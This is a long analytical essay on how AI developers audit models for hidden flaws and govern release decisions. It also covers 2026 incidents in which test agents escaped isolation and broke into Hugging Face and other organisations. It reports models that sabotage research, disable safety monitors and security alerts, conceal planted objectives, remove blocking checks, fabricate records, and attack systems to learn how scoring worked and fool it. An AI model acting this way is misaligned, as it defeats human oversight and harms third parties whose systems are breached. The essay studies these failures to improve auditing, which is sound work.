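Nobody knows for certain whether a commercial model has a hidden flaw, so finding none is little evidence of the auditors' skill. To test that skill, researchers plant a flaw in a model and challenge auditors to find it. They call such searches for hidden behaviour "alignment audits", although the auditors often have no fixed claim or standard to check against.

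Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Its objective was to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even if users were worse off, and they trained it to conceal that objective.

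*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Because only one team lacked that access, the result suggests that access mattered but does not prove it. The training data also contained documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit, and a flaw that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

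Treutlein and colleagues later used the same kind of game to test Anthropic's own audit. They mixed their three saboteur models with two harmless ones and gave all five to Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits. An automated agent had already produced transcripts and reports on each model. Bowman classified all five correctly within two hours, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless ones.

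This tested whether the audit works in an easy case. The saboteur models had no training in concealment, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Another was asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, and it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The two harmless models made the task harder, though, because they behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells.

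Auditors do much worse when someone skilled is trying to fool them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert playing an untrustworthy AI researcher carried out ten safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached misleading conclusions. Twenty-five human auditors had the full records, help from AI models and 90 minutes for each case. Their AUROC for telling sabotaged work from honest work was 0.59, not significantly better than guessing. They fully identified what the saboteur had done in 17% of opportunities. For 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage, no auditor identified even part of what was done.

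The saboteur had seen the honest results first, which a real AI system might not have. But the auditors knew that half the cases were sabotaged, and real auditors would have to find much rarer ones. At one setting, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged cases and 31% of the honest ones. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 research transcripts contain sabotage. At those rates, auditors would flag 51 of the 100 and about 3,070 honest transcripts, so fewer than 2% of the flagged transcripts would contain sabotage. The company would have to either investigate thousands of honest transcripts or start ignoring the flags.

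### Models that audit other models

No one can read thousands of long transcripts before every release, so developers use models to write the test scenarios, play the users and score the results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent built by Anthropic researchers uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 56 models, which cover 14 kinds of flaw and have learned not to confess to them. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

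The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Tools for studying a model's internals helped with some of the easier models but did worse than the best prompting tools.

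These rates may understate the investigator's skill, because a planted flaw can be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their flaw in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and far more often than an ordinary model did. The rates could also overstate how well an agent would do in practice, since a real audit team would not know which of ten guesses to believe.

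The test of Anthropic's audit exposed a different weakness. Without Bowman, the automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating conversations with all three, and its summaries of individual transcripts were almost always correct. But it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and an overall report. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A system card that reports only average scores could hide the same kind of evidence.

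Stronger models may already be better than people at some of this work. Shenoy and colleagues also gave the sabotaged experiments to AI auditors, which could not run experiments of their own. With half credit for partial answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1% at identifying the sabotage, compared with 21.9% for the humans. The difference is uncertain because the study covered only ten experiments. OpenAI's auditing agents have also found real problems. According to Infobae, they caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Nobody knows how many cases the agents missed, so their success rate is unknown.

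False alarms are also a problem, partly because models can confess to things they have not done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed a model with no planted flaw to name its secret goal. It often made one up, such as keeping users engaged. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar problem with a tool that altered models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% as it followed up these false confessions.

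Some auditing models refuse to play a malicious user convincingly. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes this as one reason risk estimates come out too low, since a test without serious attempts at misuse can't show whether the model being tested would help.

Anthropic uses Claude models to audit Claude models. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that when the evaluator and the subject come largely from the same family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Two models with similar training might overlook the same flaw or accept the same bad argument.

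Direct evidence of such bias is weak so far. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to re-audit 40 runs and found no sign that the verdict depended on the auditor. All three reliably caught obvious cheating, but that is where shared blind spots should matter least. The comparison also does not cover a model that deliberately protects a related model.

Using different auditors is worthwhile even if family bias is small. In the sabotage study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two acts of sabotage that no human had noticed. Combining the results of two auditing procedures raised Fable 5.1's score from 37.1% to 45.5%, assuming someone can pick the correct diagnosis from the two reports.

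### Why testing the final checkpoint is not enough

A developer that audits only the finished model may test it when it is best at recognising tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which show that the rate at which the model said it thought it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. An earlier checkpoint might have shown any bad tendency more openly.

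An experiment by Prasanna and colleagues shows how evidence of a flaw can disappear during training. They trained new models to imitate models with planted flaws and tested them repeatedly during the process. For some flaws, the rate at which the new model admitted the flaw rose sharply and then declined. The researchers suspect that the new models learned the flaw first and learned to hide it later. When asked most directly, the original models admitted their flaws 22% of the time on average, while the new ones reached 65% at their peak. Someone who tested only the last checkpoint would have missed some of those peaks. Training by imitation differs from how developers normally build models, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but keeping and testing earlier checkpoints is a precaution that takes few resources.

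An audit before release also comes too late to prevent harm from earlier use inside the company. OpenAI has described an agent that turned off security alerts during internal use. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, and it took this to include notifications from the monitoring system. Sabotage by an internal model could do longer-lasting damage if staff use the model to help build and test its successor. The models that engaged in sabotage at Anthropic behaved worst on that kind of internal work.

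Staff may use a different model from the one customers receive. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic gave METR an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Anthropic was also using another model internally. Tests of the released version would therefore have underestimated how much AI was speeding up research inside the company.

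UK AISI suggests testing at intervals, for example when a model in training overtakes the previous best, and again after a major update or the addition of a new tool. Apollo Research argues for assessing the training run itself, because developers and outside specialists each have knowledge that helps explain how deceptive behaviour emerges. Both approaches require the company to keep checkpoints and logs that it might otherwise delete. METR thinks no traditional evaluation before release can establish whether successive models are becoming safer or just better at evading the company's monitors, because evaluators would need deeper access to the company's internal systems.

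## How internal findings reach a release decision

Tests leave so much uncertainty that someone has to decide whether the evidence about a model is good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, assigns that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders approve or reject. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a separate procedure for large training runs and began to put it into practice.

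| | Anthropic: Risk Reports | OpenAI: releases | OpenAI: large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Experts on the staff | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | The team responsible for the run |
| Who challenges it | Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | Another employee, in a written dissent |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders | Senior research and safety leaders |
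| Who can overrule | The board and a separate trust must approve some reports | The board | Any one of those leaders can block the run |
| What reaches the board | The decision, the report and the internal feedback, after approval | A board committee oversees decisions, and the full board gets periodic briefings | The committee can read the safety case |

Less is clear about Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The internal audit scores from Stelling and colleagues do not show who at these companies can refuse a release.

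### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft, and other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

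In the ordinary case, two executives make the decision before the directors learn of it. They then have to send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the company's directors.

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A company can argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The extra check is sensible because a company in a race can almost always make this argument. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument's role is "major". It also has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

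Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual deployment decisions, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. Employees could be using the model throughout that time. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

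Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside firm or expert to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. By design, this review does not assess whether the decisions were good. Employees can also report suspected violations, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. Schuett wanted internal auditors to receive such complaints, but under Anthropic's policy most of the recipients could be managers.

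An older self-review shows what checks on procedure can achieve. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some others, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The second lapse matters more, because a badly prompted model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also had the power to change the deadline it had missed, and it doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which may well be right.

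### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging whether the conclusions are right. When it introduced the rule in February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet need outside review, although it was running trials of the process. An amendment in April also let the trust request a review at any time and required its approval for the choice of reviewers.

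A model counts as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with computing power and efficiency. If each improves threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so two years of progress in one would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

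Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, the second condition does not apply if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it by as much, keeping overall progress constant. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue. It concedes that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. This is a serious weakness because the requirement for outside review depends on the threshold.

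Once a review is required, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights make necessary. They comment on the reasoning and on whether the public redactions were justified. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

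The review's timing is weaker. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, but the two executives will normally have approved the report by then. Anthropic wants to move the review ahead of the board's consideration and may later require this.

### How a risk report argues

A Risk Report has to connect the test results that a system card can simply list. It starts with a threat model, a specific way the model could cause harm. It then gives evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves, describes the safeguards, and assesses how much risk remains. Finally, the company must explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

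Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 under the previous policy, shows why the company came to rely on arguments of this kind. That policy required a written case about misalignment once a model crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the report anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

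The company claimed that the model was below the threshold but warned about the method behind that claim. Outsiders received an "external-facing version" of the report, so they could follow the published reasoning but could not tell whether anything in the internal version would weaken it. METR's reviews of such reports are one attempt to address this problem.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out more of the steps from evidence to conclusion in its account of biological risk. The last row of the table is the judgement that every Risk Report must add.

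| Step in the argument | Anthropic's evidence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low | Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge | Outsiders can run similar tests on released models, but safeguards may block the answers |
| The evidence does not show that the risk is high either | Quick tests are not enough, and a laboratory trial left the question open | The trial has a published paper |
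| Safeguards are in place as a precaution | Classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content | Outsiders can try to get past them, but the failure rate in live use rests on the company's word |
| The benefits justify the remaining risk | The company's overall assessment | Readers can test the logic, but not the withheld evidence |

In the second step, laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More openness would not solve this, because a reader who checks the paper carefully may still not know whether its result applies to the model on sale.

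Redactions make other steps harder to check. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or avoid helping attackers. Under an amendment in effect since July, it must disclose every redaction in the public version, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. The amendment also reduced access inside the company. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the unredacted report, but now Anthropic only has to show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. That is still many more readers than an outside review would involve, and any of them could object if the public version were misleading, though they would be accusing their own employer of understating its risks.

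### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Other developers had made similar promises. The three developers' policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all set conditions for halting development and deployment. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the unilateral promise in Version 3.0 of its policy.

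Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected capability thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were ambiguous and governments moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to build some safeguards for more advanced models. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the requirements so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

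Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It accepts that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions,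 and delay if necessary.

Neither commitment covers the case that motivated the change, a close race in which one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and an amendment in April confirmed that it remains free to do so, though a company can pause without a policy that says so. The commitments also depend on information about rivals that Anthropic expects it will often lack.

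The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old pledge was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. It also says some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work.

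In its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

That preference is reasonable, but the new rules may not put the same pressure on the company as the old ones. Anthropic says the old rules pushed it to develop better classifiers, which it needed to meet its own deployment standard. It hopes that publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap will now create similar pressure. But the roadmap's goals are not binding, so the success of a requirement is little evidence that they will work. In April the company reported that it had met two of them, one of which was to launch a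 set of ambitious security research projects, a much easier goal than holding back a model.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous capability in advance. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra became the first model at that level in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

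These rules come closer than Anthropic's to requiring a stop, although people still have to judge whether a model has reached a level and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group advises on the level and type of safeguards. Its members are leaders from across OpenAI, so under the Three Lines Model it is part of management. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

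The board has more formal power, but it can overrule only the decisions it knows about. When OpenAI introduced the framework, it said that directors could hold back a model even if executives considered it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

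OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The model is therefore checked before employees start using it for practical work, which Anthropic's reporting deadlines do not require. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. This wording does not commit the company to sending every case to the group, which leaves some doubt about how many decisions reach the two bodies.

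It is also uncertain who prepares the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the work had moved to teams that build products, the second line would have weakened without any change to the written framework.

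OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May, explains how the company meets legal requirements in places such as California and the EU. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight.

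### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes borrowing the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The intended use is essential to the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the case defends a system as acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The same model might be safe enough in a closed test environment but too dangerous to connect to the internet.

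OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new and unexpected behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable. A safety case for a training run therefore has to cover a model that will change during the run.

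The case would explain how the company discourages bad behaviour during training, how it confines the model, and how it would notice if either measure failed. For example, OpenAI recommends keeping tamper-proof records of its AI agents' actions. It also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels at which this would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

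The procedure for approving a training run is more demanding than the one for releases. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of the guidelines, another employee writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

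These rules cover reinforcement learning training but not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI said it was already putting them into practice, and in November it listed safety cases among its new processes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

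### Could these procedures stop a model?

A procedure that can stop a model's release needs a threshold the company set beforehand, a person with the authority to refuse, and a record of any dissent. Without the threshold, the company can adjust its standard after seeing the result. If nobody can refuse, a bad result is reported but can't stop the release. The record lets a board or auditor check later whether the decision-makers had heard the objections.

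Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds in stages. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough below the danger level. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Version 3 similarly replaces lists of required safeguards, which Anthropic found too rigid for future models, with a description of what a convincing argument would have to show. This approach is more adaptable and probably leads to better analysis, but outsiders will find it harder to say that the company broke its rule.

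OpenAI's capability levels are firmer, and its training guidelines include one stop that does not need an executive's decision. A training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. An auditor could test this by triggering an alert and waiting. In November OpenAI also proposed industry-wide limits that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one of the proposed measures is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Calculating perplexity is easier than judging whether safeguards are sufficient, but a model's score would not by itself show how dangerous it was.

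Both companies have people who can refuse a release. OpenAI used this power when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards. But the companies mostly lack anyone who can refuse a release and is not responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest among the executives, but the same officer interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board must approve those changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic can therefore remove an inconvenient rule, but it must publish the change by the date it takes effect.

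OpenAI's training procedure handles dissent best, because someone must record the objections and the training team must answer them. Anthropic passes internal feedback to the board and the trust, so executives cannot keep criticism to themselves. But its policy does not require executives to answer the feedback or anyone to make it public. An auditor at Anthropic could check whether a critical comment reached the directors, but might find no record of why the chief executive overruled it.

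## Why self-assessment falls short

The release procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI work only if staff notice a problem and tell someone who can act on it. In 2026, models from both companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The companies took between nine days and almost four months to find out.

Such failures happen partly because a company that assesses itself gains from a favourable result, writes its own standard, may share blind spots with its auditors, and decides what the public learns. An internal audit function that reports to the board would reduce some of these problems more than others. The incidents do not test this directly, because neither company had committed to such a function in the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined.

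### When the companies found out

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on the test environment to contain the models. OpenAI (2026) called that environment "highly isolated" when it disclosed the attack on 21 July.

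The isolation had already failed in late May, when agents reached the internet without permission and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cyber test but said the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut it down, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

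Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, after a new alert about activity on its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI then searched its past test and training runs and found another case. In June, an agent researching medical spending had gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released to Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August,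 but the company did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. It sent the message to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for a day and a half.

Anthropic had also relied on isolation. It told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests run with Irregular, an outside security firm, had left them connected. Three models got into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest case in April. Anthropic found these cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, according to Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

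| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 19 June | April |
| Company found out | 20 July, 9 days later | By 12 August, 54 days later | 24 July, 85 to 114 days later |
| Company began telling those affected | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, 29 days later | 27 July, 3 days later |
| Public learned of the company's role | 21 July, 1 day later | 24 September, 14 days later | 30 July, 3 days later |

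Each delay in the table is measured from the date in the row above. Anthropic's delay is a range because the day in April is missing. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 84, because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI's delay was longer than the nine days given for Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen agents on the internet about six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it.

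### The company gains from a favourable result

Schuett's warning about staff who face a costly pause applies to tests as well as launches. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity". Stopping the test in June would also have slowed research. That may have swayed the on-call staff who let it continue, or they may have misjudged an unfamiliar alert. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so no launch depended on it.

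Anthropic interpreted its own models' behaviour and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mostly with the test setup and not with the models. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion because it sells the models. The conclusion is partly right, because the prompts had misinformed the models, and one model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But Opus 4.7 continued an attack after deciding that it was probably in a real environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). An assessor with no financial interest in the models might have given that more weight.

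Internal auditors can reduce this conflict among staff, since their pay need not depend on finishing a test or launching a model. After the June alert, an auditor could have asked who let the test run and whether anyone senior knew. But she would still work for the company, and if she owned its shares, a delay would cost her money too. The directors who receive her findings must also consider the company's finances. Reporting to them therefore protects her from the managers she checks, but not from the company's interest in a good result.

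### The company writes its own standard

Asked about the Medicare delay at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had also been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary disclosures. An auditor who checked compliance during those 29 days might have found no broken rule, even though Kwon called the response inadequate.

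OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September, promising to err on the side of transparency even when unsure how much an incident mattered. Kwon said the company would now notify organisations before it fully understood what had happened, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Auditors can compare OpenAI's conduct with these promises, but OpenAI can change them.

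The June alert exposed a similar gap. Staff had to use their own judgement about whether to let the test continue. OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate. For the most severe alerts, it expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had fallen under that rule, letting the test continue would have violated it, because staff knew the activity was real.

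Internal auditors can tell the board that a rule is missing or too weak, as the auditor in the invented example did with the approval form. A warning in the spring that OpenAI had no clear procedure for misbehaving agents would have been valuable. But the auditors would have faced the lack of settled best practices that Schuett described, and their recommendation would have taken effect only if the company accepted it.

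### Auditors can share the company's blind spots

Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test machines were offline. An internal auditor who read the test plan and the prompts would probably have believed the same. To discover the mistake, she would have had to try to reach the internet from one of the machines or read the network logs. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic conceded it could have done more to review its logs and transcripts. Using an outside specialist did not prevent the mistake, because the connection ran through the specialist's own test environment.

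Responders at OpenAI learned in June that agents were passing messages to one another, but when the company repaired its systems in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand how much those messages mattered. An auditor who interviewed only those leaders would have missed this, but one who read the on-call records might have spotted it. An audit team with unrestricted access could therefore have contributed more here than another committee of executives.

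OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding agents that staff used, rather than on research runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for, and the next failure may look different.

### The reasoning-grading error

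Some blind spots are easier to remove. Developers who monitor a model's written reasoning try not to reward or punish that reasoning, because the model may learn to make it look harmless without changing its behaviour. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or punished reasoning when training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. In part of the reinforcement learning, the AI graders that scored the models' work could also see their reasoning.

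OpenAI found the error after it built a program to detect this kind of grading and ran it on past training. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the models' reasoning to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Internal review should catch failures like this because the rule is simple, the system can record what each grader receives, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. An auditor could check every training run, and could test the check itself by planting a misconfigured run to see whether anyone notices.

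The consequences of the error are harder to establish. OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Outside researchers who commented on a draft mostly agreed, but thought the evidence ruled out a large effect better than a small one. If a model had mentioned a worrying goal in one transcript out of a thousand and the grading had taught it to stop doing so, OpenAI's published tests might not have revealed the change. Readers also could not calculate how strongly the grading had pushed the models, because the scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive.

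### The company chooses what to disclose

Outsiders may be unable to reproduce a number that a company publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. To check the figure, an outsider would need the records of the work, the instructions to the rating models and a sample of tasks that people had rated independently. Anthropic has reasons to overstate or understate the figure, since a high one makes Claude look capable but could also mean that the company needs stricter safeguards. The subject matters because Anthropic's threshold for requiring an outside review depends partly on how far AI has automated or accelerated research.

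Companies also control when information comes out. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its technical report, which described the missed warnings, 36 days after the first announcement. It left out the instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini notes, and limited the outside investigation to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. Other developers have also disclosed incidents weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

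An organisation with an intruder in its systems can start protecting itself before anyone understands the intruder's motives. This weighs against waiting, though the risk that early accounts are wrong is a reasonable argument for it. OpenAI first said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions, but the outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

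The law did not clearly fill the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was never put on the market.

Internal audit helps least with disclosure. Auditors can make sure directors know what the company has not made public, and can recommend publishing it. But outsiders learn of the auditors' findings only if the company agrees to release them.

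### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

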